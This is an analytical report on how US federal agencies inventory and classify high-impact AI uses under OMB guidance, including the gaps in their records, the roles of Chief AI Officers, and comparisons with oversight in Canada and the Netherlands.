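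Homeland Security posted its update in July. FedScoop found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But it had removed the high-impact label from a border agency's mobile identity tool without giving a reason, and deleted the tool's previously published safeguard information. It also moved a license plate tracking tool back to "pilot" and emptied its safeguard fields, though the tool had been operating since September 2025. Two other high-impact tools went out of service: a score dating from 2019 that estimated whether immigrants would abscond, and a résumé screener only a few months old. The public record does not show whether the deadline played a role.

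No government-wide count of compliance since the deadline appears to be public. Brookings found information missing for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses, but that figure probably reflects mostly what agencies had posted in January. The Treasury's tax inspector general looked beyond the inventory forms at five deployed high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov, though staff told the auditors they had checked the data. The IRS promised to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months late. Under M-25-21, it should not have been running the unassessed tools in the meantime without a waiver.

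### Why agencies classify so differently

Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, or 12.3% of all entries. They are concentrated in a few departments.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Share of its inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | about 113 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | more than 50 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | under 1% |
| NASA | 1 | under 1% |

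The shares come from FedScoop, and the VA's count comes from Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. The first three departments have about a quarter of the government's entries but around 85% of the high-impact ones. In the rest of the government, only 2% or 3% of entries are high-impact.

Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this. The VA treats patients, and the Justice Department investigates and prosecutes people, so their tools often bear on people's health or liberty. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are strict. It had considered three uses potentially high-impact but concluded after assessing them that they were not.

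This explanation is weaker for HHS. Its rate would likely be lower than the VA's because much of its work is paying for care and funding research, but Brookings found that 89 of its entries support health and medical services. HHS reported only two high-impact uses, both in pre-deployment, and none in operation. Another planned tool would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships, but the inventory does not even list it as presumed high-impact. This seems inconsistent with a definition that names access to education. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

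Agencies also interpret the "principal basis" test differently. In the consolidated inventory, 110 uses are labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not," and many agencies gave the test as their reason. Agencies also usually cited it when they downgraded uses between 2024 and 2025. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security applied it to ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, on the grounds that its outputs are "limited to normalized address data." An address can still matter a great deal if officers act on it. Reasonable officials can disagree about such cases. Managers at the Small Business Administration, for example, told their inspector general that a tool for flagging fraudulent loans was not high-impact, and the inspector general disagreed.

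Agencies have a motive to avoid the label, because it brings work and a deadline. The changes around April 2026 could reflect that motive, but they could also reflect agencies' first careful review of their lists. Deleting published safeguard information, as Homeland Security did, looks worse than changing a label, since the department had already done the work, but the public evidence does not establish intent. The gap between the VA and NASA is probably due mostly to the different work they do, and much of the low figure at HHS is probably due to a narrow reading of the test. OMB could learn more by asking one team to classify a sample of entries from several agencies without seeing the agencies' own classifications.

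### The hiring memo and the case for a narrow test

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, interprets "principal basis" in detail in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, issued on August 27, 2026. The document advises that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, summarizing applicants' qualifications and checking files for missing documents. OPM consulted OMB, but the advice is not an OMB ruling, and each agency still has to make and document its own determination.

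OPM asks what in fact justifies the decision. The AI's summary is not a principal basis if an official reads the application, weighs it against the job's requirements and reaches an independent conclusion. It is a principal basis if the official merely approves what the AI produced, even if the agency's procedures call this step a review.

The conditions get stricter as the AI does more. A tool that scores or ranks candidates can avoid the high-impact label only if an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted rating plan and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can check how the tool arrived at a score, OPM considers the use likely to be high-impact even when a human certifies the result. The memo covers only hiring, but the program manager's second description of the fraud model would fail the same test, because the score is the only justification for the two-month hold.

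OPM argues that the test should be narrow because caution has drawbacks. According to OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and agencies had held back from using AI because they read the high-impact standard too broadly. A narrow test also makes sense outside hiring, because staff who write an impact assessment for a tool that finds missing forms have less time to test one that scores benefit claims. Copilot at Oak Ridge probably should not have been classified as high-impact, assuming that employees used it for ordinary office work. Applicants keep some protection when a use is not high-impact, because agencies must still apply veterans' preference correctly, make the process accessible to disabled people and keep each hiring action auditable.

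A broader test would be easier to apply. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested to FedScoop that the test be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That would remove most of the arguments over how a use is described, but it would also cover many minor tools.

The weakness of OPM's approach is that a summary or recommendation can shape an official's judgment even when the official reads the whole file. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but called its treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" of this problem. Homeland Security had classified its résumé screener as high-impact before retiring it. Under OPM's reading, another agency could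 run a similar tool without the safeguards if its officials reviewed every application independently.

That condition takes staff time, and in October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). OPM does tell agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the record themselves. It also plans to include AI-assisted steps in its oversight of the hiring authority it has delegated to agencies, which would let it compare what officials wrote in the files with what the AI recommended.

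## Why central officials lose track of AI systems

An agency can test or reclassify a system only if somebody at headquarters knows about it. Agencies have struggled to compile complete lists since the inventory began, mostly for ordinary administrative reasons. Agencies count different things, software gains AI features after purchase, bureaus don't compare their purchases, and the inventory comes out only once a year.

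### The early inventories

In 2020, researchers outside the agencies compiled a list of agencies' AI uses for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reports that this took a large team, partly because somebody had to decide whether each tool counted as machine learning. Executive Order 13960 then required agencies to list their own AI uses.

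In October and November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford searched public sources for AI inventories from up to 220 agencies. They found that roughly half or more had published none, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning. An agency could have given OMB its inventory without posting it, so the study may have missed inventories that OMB had.

The researchers blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. They recommended that government-wide mandates specify which agencies and bureaus must comply, which applications count as AI, and how to interpret an agency's silence.

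The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024, and its late first inventory listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. SBA officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). Anyone looking for the SBA's inventory in 2023 could not have known whether the agency had no AI, had not looked for any, or had neglected to file.

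In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had listed a total of about 1,200 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, but that 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Some inventories left out the stage a use had reached, and two included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

GAO recommended that each of the 15 agencies correct its inventory. Its public tracker shows all 15 recommendations as open, with notes from 2024. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had each sent a newer inventory, and GAO found gaps in both. Transportation had compiled its inventory using the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy.

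According to the tracker, the four recommendations that agencies have carried out concern other matters, such as programs that rotate employees between agencies. But the tracker's notes on the inventories predate the 2024 and 2025 rounds, and FedScoop judged that the process generally improved with the 2024 round. Some of the 15 agencies may well have fixed the faults even though GAO hasn't closed the recommendation.

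### What counts as one use

Officials cannot tell whether a list of AI uses is complete until they agree on what each entry represents. In its 2023 report, GAO described a use case as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve, while OMB now counts scenarios in which AI is used. An agency that counts the problems it applies AI to will get a different total from one that counts AI products.

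The VA's inventory lists specific ultrasound machines, with one entry for the Vivid iq and another for three related models, the Vivid E80, E90 and E95 (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*). Another hospital system might reasonably list "interpreting ultrasound images" once. Listing machines separately lengthens the VA's inventory and may partly explain its large number of high-impact entries.

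Changes in what counts as research have also affected agencies' totals. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department said that a clarified definition of research and development lowered their totals for 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). OMB's change in wording for 2025 then helped raise NASA's total again. Because definitions affected the total in both years, an official who took it as a measure of NASA's AI activity would have been misled each time.

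Other governments have not settled on a unit for their AI registers either. To compare national registers, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) had to include lists of systems, algorithms, projects or use cases.

### AI that arrives without a purchase

Central offices often learn about software when somebody asks for money to buy it or permission to connect it to the network. An agency can acquire AI without making either request. Suppose the disability agency had never bought a fraud-scoring model, but the vendor of its existing claims software added a fraud score in a routine update. The contract and product name would stay the same, and the score would appear in the inventory only if somebody read the vendor's release notes and realized that the agency now had an AI use to report.

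The best-documented federal example is Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named it on their consolidated forms for 2025. Those forms don't cover what data employees give the assistant or who checks its output, so there is no account of the individual uses of the most widespread AI in the government.

OMB changed how it asked about common commercial AI between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the question was part of each use case's entry, and 39.0% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports. In 2025 each agency answered once for its whole staff, and 86.7% reported this use. Adoption surely grew, but Das and colleagues think the easier format accounts for some of the rise. OMB therefore learned more about which agencies had these tools but less about how they used them.

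Employees can also use AI on their own, for example by pasting a draft letter into a free chatbot through a personal account. The agency then has no contract, license or approval that would reveal the use. There is little public evidence of how often federal employees do this, but GAO documented conditions that make it tempting. Officials at three agencies said security authorizations delayed their acquisition of commercial generative AI. Six of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed had trouble keeping their rules on appropriate use up to date, and Energy Department officials said it was hard to write a policy that fully defined the technology and its limits.

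GAO did not report that anyone had used an unapproved tool as a result. Agency-approved chatbots are now common, which probably reduces the temptation to use unapproved ones, but employees may still be tempted by an outside product that is better or has fewer restrictions.

### One product in several bureaus

Bureaus in the same department often use the same product without coordinating. The Justice Department's inventory had two entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR," a commercial service for looking up people and businesses. One came from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the other from the U.S. National Central Bureau, which handles the country's dealings with Interpol. Separate entries make sense if the bureaus use the service differently, but the inventory doesn't link them. If one bureau found a fault, an official at headquarters would have to search by product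 name to find out who else was affected.

The bureaus may also describe the same product in contradictory ways. PATTERN is a score that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Both of its 2024 entries labeled it as affecting people's rights. According to Das and colleagues, the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact in 2025 but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not, and the Justice Department published both answers.

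### Staff turnover

The official who chose a tool may be the only person who knows why the agency bought it, what the vendor promised and which settings the staff changed. At the disability agency, a new program manager could inherit the threshold of 80 without learning that it was only the vendor's default.

A 2026 GAO review of AI purchasing found a weakness that makes such losses more likely, and recommended that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically and share them. All four agreed. Lessons that nobody writes down are lost when staff leave. This evidence is indirect, because GAO was studying purchasing and did not trace a particular system that an agency forgot after someone resigned. Turnover is a plausible cause of missing entries, but it is the least documented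 of the causes discussed here.

### A yearly list of systems that change monthly

M-25-21 encourages but does not require agencies to update their public inventories between the yearly rounds, and many uses change considerably in that time. Das and colleagues tracked 1,261 uses whose stage was clear in both 2024 and 2025, and 36% had moved to a different stage. By the next inventory, agencies had retired 128 of the 543 uses they were planning or developing in 2024.

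OMB's merged file from April does not show that Homeland Security has since retired the Hurricane Score, which rated immigrants' risk of absconding. Smaller changes are harder to detect because a vendor can replace the model behind a service without changing the name or contract, and the inventory has no field for the model's version.

Some gaps may be deliberate. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. When an answer is missing, the public cannot tell whether an official withheld it or never got around to providing it.

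### Matching entries across three inventories

The public file for 2024 has no identification numbers. The files for 2023 and 2025 have them, but in different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries have none. Das and colleagues therefore had to work out which entries in OMB's files for the three years described the same use.

The researchers compared entries only within the same agency. For 2024 and 2025, they first linked entries whose titles matched exactly or where one long title began with the other, which gave 1,162 pairs. When exact matches included duplicate titles, they used the bureau's name to tell them apart. A program then scored each possible pairing of the remaining entries from 0 to 1, with 72% of the weight on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the bureau. An algorithm chose the best one-to-one pairings, and one researcher reviewed the 186 that passed the cutoffs and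 accepted 170.

Some of these decisions were close. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, with a score of 0.51, even though their descriptions had no measurable similarity. The reviewer rejected a match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool," which scored 0.48. If each use had a permanent number, neither decision would have required judgment.

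The method matched 1,332 of the 2024 entries (62%) to 2025 entries. The other 2024 entries might describe uses that ended, but agencies could also have renamed, merged or split them. The method found 254 matches between 2023 and 2024, and only 150 uses that appeared in all three years. No accepted match relied on an identification number.

The researchers call the result "palimpsestic accountability," after palimpsests, manuscripts that scribes scraped and wrote over. Each inventory replaces the last, and the public has to work out what changed. The researchers describe three ways this happens, which they call redrawing, gating and overwriting.

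**Redrawing** means that OMB changes the questions. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Some changes were improvements. Blank answers about who developed a system fell from about one in five to under 3%, and 99.3% of entries now name a type of AI. One of the types is "agentic AI," so an entry can show that a use involves an AI agent. But OMB also stopped asking whether documentation of a system's performance and purpose was available inside the agency. In 2024, only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation, and readers cannot tell from the 2025 file whether that improved.

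**Gating** means that an agency's classification of a use determines which questions the agency must answer about it. The table compares the matched uses' 2024 labels with their 2025 labels.

| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

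Most uses kept an equivalent label, but 44 of the 272 in the top category left it. Agencies had to write a justification for the 16 in the "presumed" column, but not for the 28 that moved straight to "not high-impact." Of those 28 entries, 18 gave no reason, including all of the VA's. An agency could therefore avoid writing a justification by denying that a use was ever presumed high-impact, instead of accepting the presumption and rebutting it.

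Some of the 44 changes may have been correct, but the written justifications are a poor guide to which ones, because agencies reused them. In the 2025 inventory, 109 entries in the "presumed" category had a justification, and agencies used only 69 different texts. All 32 Justice Department justifications used the same sentence, which recited the definition of high-impact AI. One was for LexisNexis Accurint, another commercial records service, whose entry described the same outputs in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the department left the question about an impact assessment blank, and after the reclassification it no longer had to answer.

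**Overwriting** means that an agency answers a question again and the new answer replaces the old one in the current file. The researchers compared only uses for which the agency was required to answer in both years, so that a change in the rules would not be mistaken for a change in candor. They looked closely at four questions, which covered how the agency obtained the system, the data behind it, personal information and security authorization. One agency, evidently the Justice Department, supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared in 2025, and another, evidently the VA, accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

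Government-wide trends in completeness are hard to interpret because two departments filled in the form differently, and their changes largely determined the totals. Even when a department answers a question, the answer may mean little. The Interior Department said in 2024 that most of its matched uses had a security authorization, and in 2025 that most did not, with 52 changing from yes to no. An authorization can cover a larger system that contains the AI, so officials may have read the question differently in the two years.

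The study examines only what agencies wrote, and the researchers did not observe how anyone used the systems. They chose the scoring weights and cutoffs themselves, without an established benchmark to test them against, and they may have missed uses that agencies renamed heavily. They read closely only the entries with the most safeguards to report, a minority of the inventory, and did not measure how consistently different readers would interpret them. Agencies had to report on impact assessments in both years for only 26 matched uses, too few to show whether their reporting on safeguards improved or worsened. Outsiders can't check the matches until the researchers release their linked data, which they plan to do once a venue accepts the paper.

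The central finding doesn't depend much on these choices, since most matches are between identical titles. Only a large number of wrong matches could account for a department appearing to leave the same question blank in every entry.

### The Care Assessment Needs Score

The VA's Care Assessment Needs Score estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying. In an unusually informative 2024 entry for the score, the VA wrote that the data included patients' demographics, medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, use of health care, social circumstances and vital signs. It also listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, and socioeconomic status as model variables, and said that the use did not involve personally identifiable information.

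After reading those answers, a researcher might have asked whether the score was equally accurate for patients of different races, and a privacy lawyer might have asked how a model could use individual patients' laboratory results and medications without involving identifiable information.

In the 2025 entry, all three answers are blank. The VA left the question on personal information blank for all 159 matched uses that required an answer, so this was evidently not a decision about one score. Das and colleagues found no sign that the system itself had changed. The VA later filled in the safeguard fields for many of its high-impact uses, but those fields would not replace the missing description of the data.

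Someone who compares the two files can still recover the 2024 answers, but must first confirm that the entries describe the same system. Even then, the answers may no longer be true.

### Comparing the inventory with other federal records

Agencies describe some of the same systems in other public documents. Under the Privacy Act, an agency must publish a notice when it keeps records that staff retrieve by a person's name or identifying number. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it generally needs OMB's approval before it asks ten or more people the same questions. If the disability agency began asking applicants about recent moves for use in its fraud score, the request for approval might reveal a data source missing from the inventory entry.

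*Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), by Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, compared the AI inventory with these privacy notices and information-collection requests, and matched 2024 inventory entries to those from 2025. Das and colleagues, who call it the closest precedent for their own work, report that it ran into similar obstacles. The documents share no permanent identifier, and they describe systems at different levels of detail. A privacy notice may cover a whole database that several AI tools use, while an inventory entry covers one tool. The inventory's yearly cycle also makes it harder to tell which descriptions were current at the same time.

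### Repairs and what they would cost

Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers for AI uses, with links between entries when an agency renames, merges, splits or moves a use. They also want OMB to keep old answers visible and log every change to the questions. They do not estimate the cost of these proposals, which would require very different amounts of work.

Identifiers should take little work to introduce, because agencies already number their entries for OMB. The VA's number for the Care Assessment Needs Score in the 2025 file is VA-24-5501, which suggests that the department assigned it for the 2024 inventory and kept it. OMB could require every agency to keep its numbers from year to year and publish them. Officials would still have to decide some difficult cases, such as whether the disability agency's fraud score is the same use after a different vendor rebuilds it.

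Keeping a version history should take little extra work, because OMB publishes its merged files on GitHub, which stores earlier versions automatically. The additional work would be to connect the yearly files and mark why an answer is missing. A blank can mean that the agency ignored the question or that an update is pending. The researchers want the file to distinguish these cases from answers that the law protects and questions that no longer apply.

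Other governments need to fix the same problems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that in Germany, the same AI application sometimes appears on several public platforms under different names or descriptions. Two German platforms examined in the paper did not keep past versions of their entries. Canada plans to replace its first federal AI register by the end of 2026, and could include permanent identifiers in the new one from the start, when they are easiest to add.

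Explaining reclassifications would take more staff time, though still not much. Das and colleagues propose that an agency state the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Among the matched uses, 44 left the top category and 13 entered it from the "neither" group. If each explanation took half a day, one employee could write all 57 in about six weeks. Checking the explanations would take more work. The Justice Department's 32 identical sentences show that agencies can satisfy a requirement to give reasons without examining the particular use, so someone at OMB would have to read each explanation and return those that lacked substance.

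The researchers' most demanding proposal is that agencies document human oversight of each system: when a person reviews the output, what evidence, time and training that person has, and whether they can reject it. Agencies would have to interview the staff who use each tool, and do so again when procedures change. It would make sense to begin with high-impact uses already in operation, where errors can do the most harm.

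These changes would make it easier to follow a use of AI that an agency has reported, but they would not reveal uses it has missed. Nearly half of the agencies' plans for complying with OMB's 2024 memorandum did not explain how they would make their inventories comprehensive, according to research that Das and colleagues cite. After comparing the Internal Revenue Service's internal and public inventories, GAO recommended in 2026 that the agency check the quality of its entries and tell staff more clearly what to report, so that every use would be included. The IRS agreed. Software might be able to detect some uses automatically, but for now agencies depend largely on staff in each office to notice that they are using AI and report it, and this work has to be repeated for every inventory.

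## Who is responsible, and other ways to divide the work

M-25-21 leaves most of the work of finding and controlling AI to the agencies that use it, and OMB does not approve individual uses. Other governments give more of this work to central offices, independent regulators or the people a decision affects.

### What each office can see and stop

| Office | What it sees | What it can stop | Is adoption part of its job? |
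|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | What staff and vendors report | Any of the agency's AI uses | Yes |
| Chief AI Officer | The inventory, high-impact labels, pilots and waivers | Pilots and waivers; can also reclassify a use as high-impact | Yes |
| Agency governance board | What its member offices bring to it | Depends on the powers the agency gives it | Yes, alongside risk |
| Council of Chief AI Officers | What members share | Nothing inside a particular agency | Yes |
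| Federal chief information officer | Reports to OMB, and the council's discussions | Nothing directly under M-25-21 | Yes |
| OMB | Inventories, waivers, compliance plans and anything it requests | Can change the rules or press an agency through its budget | Yes |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Products on its contracts and shared platforms | Can withdraw its own services, but not switch off another agency's system | Yes, as a supplier |

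An agency head has the most power over a system but may hear of a problem late. OMB tells agency heads to let trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risk. At the disability agency, that official could be the program manager, who knows the work and can act quickly but has a backlog to clear.

The Chief AI Officer keeps the inventory, oversees the safeguards, advises the agency head, promotes adoption and sets up the process for independent review. OMB makes agencies and their Chief AI Officers responsible for ending high-impact uses that lack the required safeguards. But M-25-21 does not clearly let the officer switch off a tool over the objections of the program that runs it, so an officer who wanted to do that would need the agency head's support.

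A Chief AI Officer's rank affects how easily the officer can get what the job requires. In the roughly two dozen large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, the officer must be a senior executive or the equivalent. In smaller agencies, the officer can be at grade 14 of the government's main pay scale, one grade below the top. Agencies of either kind may appoint an existing official with significant AI expertise.

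Only the large agencies must have a governance board. The agency's deputy head chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and its members include officials for privacy, civil rights, law, budget and cybersecurity. Some of these members have no particular interest in wider AI use, so the board is a natural place to raise objections. But M-25-21 does not require the board to review each high-impact use, and it gives the privacy and civil rights officials no veto.

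The government-wide council is mainly a forum that OMB convenes to coordinate agencies' use of AI and share templates. It will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called it the "primary venue" for cooperation on AI adoption, according to MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator*. The council has much to coordinate, since Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counted 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026, up from 472 in 2022.

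The CAIO Council's web page, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council*, lists Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as the council's leader. The page may be out of date, because he was due to leave OMB at the end of August 2026. *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, published by GovCIO Media & Research in July, reported that while at OMB he was also acting director of GSA's technology services. He therefore helped supervise agencies' technology while running a part of GSA that supplies it to them.

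GSA's role as a supplier is growing. The Action Plan calls for a GSA "procurement toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several AI models. GSA also offers USAi, a shared AI platform that agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are evaluating. A shared platform could let GSA see usage across agencies, but GSA would not see what happens to a benefit claim after a caseworker uses the chat tool.

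Each of these offices has duties besides safeguards. M-25-21 does not mention bonuses or performance ratings, so whether an official gains personally from adoption depends on the agency. But OMB expects a Chief AI Officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so an officer who delays a popular tool is failing at part of the job. Combining promotion and safeguards has advantages, since program offices may be more willing to consult an official who can help them get software than one who can only refuse it. But nobody in the chain can assume that a delay won't hurt their own record.

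### Chief AI Officers with a second post

In 2025 FedScoop identified 17 Chief AI Officers. Five were also chief information officers, five held senior data posts and three were chief technology officers. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, dated October 19, 2026, names a current officer for ten of the 15 departments. At least seven of these officers also hold another technology or data post, or have a title that combines one with the AI role. Four of the ten hold the AI role in an acting capacity.

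The same list gives the officer as "unknown" at Energy, Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. It is also unclear about Interior, whose listed officer appears to have changed jobs in February. The posts marked "unknown" may be filled, because the list relies partly on agency web pages and LinkedIn profiles. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when the officer changes or the post becomes vacant, so OMB should know more than the public does.

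The uncertainty matters most at the three departments that together have most of the high-impact entries. Veterans Affairs has an acting Chief AI Officer, and the public can't readily tell who holds the post at Justice or Homeland Security. Homeland Security's officer left in August, a month before the department issued the directive that lets its Chief AI Officer waive internal AI rules.

Deloitte's *2025 Federal CDO Survey* found that 30% of federal chief data officers were also Chief AI Officers. This is weak evidence because only about 23 of the 189 people who received the survey (12%) responded.

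Taka Ariga, who held three posts at once at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that combining jobs can speed up decisions and clarify who is accountable. A chief data officer already knows whether the agency's data are good enough for a model, and a small agency may not be able to afford another executive. But Ariga also said that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not." Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, the survey's co-sponsor, said officials were coping by cutting back on contact with companies and the public.

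The more serious problem is that the two jobs can conflict. A chief information officer who chose the disability agency's claims software would, as Chief AI Officer, have to decide whether its fraud score needs safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separated the two posts in June 2026, when Caroline Carusone took over as Chief AI Officer from the chief information officer. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, reports that she also directs one of the commission's programs, so she may now oversee AI that serves her own staff. That overlap is probably manageable at an agency with four inventory entries, but it would be harder to manage at a department as large as Veterans Affairs.

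Australian agencies have two separate roles, an accountable official for the responsible use of AI and a chief AI officer who is meant to drive adoption. An agency can still give both roles to one person, as the federal police and the securities regulator planned to do. Government guidance recommends that an agency doing so state explicitly how it will manage the tension between the roles, according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*. OMB could ask American agencies for a similar statement, which would take almost no effort.

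### Four arrangements compared

A government could leave these decisions with agencies, send the risky ones to a central office, create a separate overseer, or publish enough information for outsiders to object. The ratings below are rough judgments, and each depends on how well the government staffs the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Information | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
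| Agency self-governance under central rules | Best on daily use | Strong on the program, uneven on AI | Low | Fast | Low at the center, spread across agencies |
| Central approval of risky systems | Mostly what agencies submit | Can pool scarce specialists | Moderate | Slow before launch | Moderate |
| Separate regulator or inspector general for AI | Can demand records | High if it can recruit | High, with legal protection | Usually acts after launch | High |
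| Publication with rights of challenge | Good on individual harm | Depends on who objects | High | No delay to launch, slow remedy | Low for agencies, high for challengers |

The best argument for self-governance is that agency staff understand how an output affects people. An outside reviewer of the fraud model would see a score from 0 to 100, while a caseworker knows that holding an application can leave someone unable to pay rent. Agency staff can also correct a bad threshold the same afternoon they notice it.

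However, agencies that classify their own uses can avoid work by not labeling them high-impact. Many also lack the expertise to govern AI themselves. Brookings found that just under 3% of the government's technical job postings since 2016 mentioned AI. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which the inventory shows who developed them. An agency that relies on its vendor for both the model and the knowledge of how it works governs its own AI use only formally.

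### Central approval and Canada's scored assessment

A program manager might avoid the safeguards by describing her model favorably, and a central office could prevent that. Because the office would see many similar systems, it could notice when one department calls a résumé screener high-impact and another doesn't. It would not need a large staff. If a specialist spent two weeks on each of the 445 high-impact entries in the 2025 inventory, the work would take about 19 people one year.

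Delay is a stronger objection to central approval than cost. A model that helps doctors find tumors does no good while it awaits approval. The central office would also base its decisions mainly on documents the agency wrote, and people might still rely on its approval long after the vendor had changed the model. An office in the same administration may also be as eager for AI adoption as the agencies are.

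Canada requires central approval only for the highest-risk systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment in administrative decisions. This scope is broader than the American "principal basis" test, because a department can't avoid the directive merely by having an official make the final decision.

Before launch, the department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of roughly 100 questions. Some ask about risk, such as whether the people affected are vulnerable and whether a wrong decision is reversible. Others ask about mitigation, such as data checks and consultation. The risk answers produce a raw score. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The result, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one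 of four levels. The main duties in the directive's 2023 version were as follows:

| Level and score | Likely effect | Outside expert review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Little or none, brief | None | The system may | None |
| II (26–50%) | Moderate, short-term | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III (51–75%) | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person | The department's top civil servant |
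| IV (76–100%) | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

From level II upward, the department also had to tell people that it was using automation and explain decisions that went against them.

If the disability agency's fraud model had a raw score of 56%, it would be at level III, where a person must make the final decision and the department's top civil servant must approve the system. If the agency reported enough mitigation, the deduction would bring the score below 50%, and neither duty would apply. The deduction sensibly rewards agencies for adding safeguards, but because the agency answers the questions itself, it can also lower its obligations by overstating its mitigation.

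The graded system still has an advantage over the American yes-or-no label. A department that disagrees about one answer may move down a level but keeps some duties. It must also publish the completed questionnaire, so outsiders can see which answers produced the score. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) recommend that the United States adopt similar risk assessments. They would add a public comment period, which Canada lacks, and require agencies to respond to the comments before sensitive uses begin.

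Canadian departments appear to have complied slowly. In 2024, researchers at Western University led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, when departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments. Many of the tools did not make or support decisions about individuals, and others predated the directive, so the gap does not measure violations. Canada's first federal AI register, launched in 2025, covers more than 400 systems. The register makes it easier to ask why a particular system has no published assessment, but being listed does not mean a system needed one.

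### A separate regulator

An independent regulator could investigate an agency without having a stake in whether its AI program looks successful. It could also penalize the agency, which an internal AI officer would be very unlikely to do to their own employer. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully handling the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. The tax administration had used nationality in a system that automatically marked applications as risky.

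The Dutch case also shows the main weakness. The fine came years after the tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and it moved money between parts of the state without compensating the parents. In 2023 the authority set up a unit to coordinate the oversight of algorithms, which may help it find problems sooner. The unit is not a single AI regulator, because supervisors of particular sectors, such as health care, keep their own powers.

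Another objection to an AI inspector general in the United States is that agencies already have inspectors general who can examine AI. A new office would compete with them for the same few specialists. It would make most sense for problems that affect several agencies, such as a faulty product they all use. For a single program like the fraud model, giving the existing inspector general more technical staff would probably be cheaper and quicker.

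### Publication and rights of challenge in France, Britain and the Netherlands

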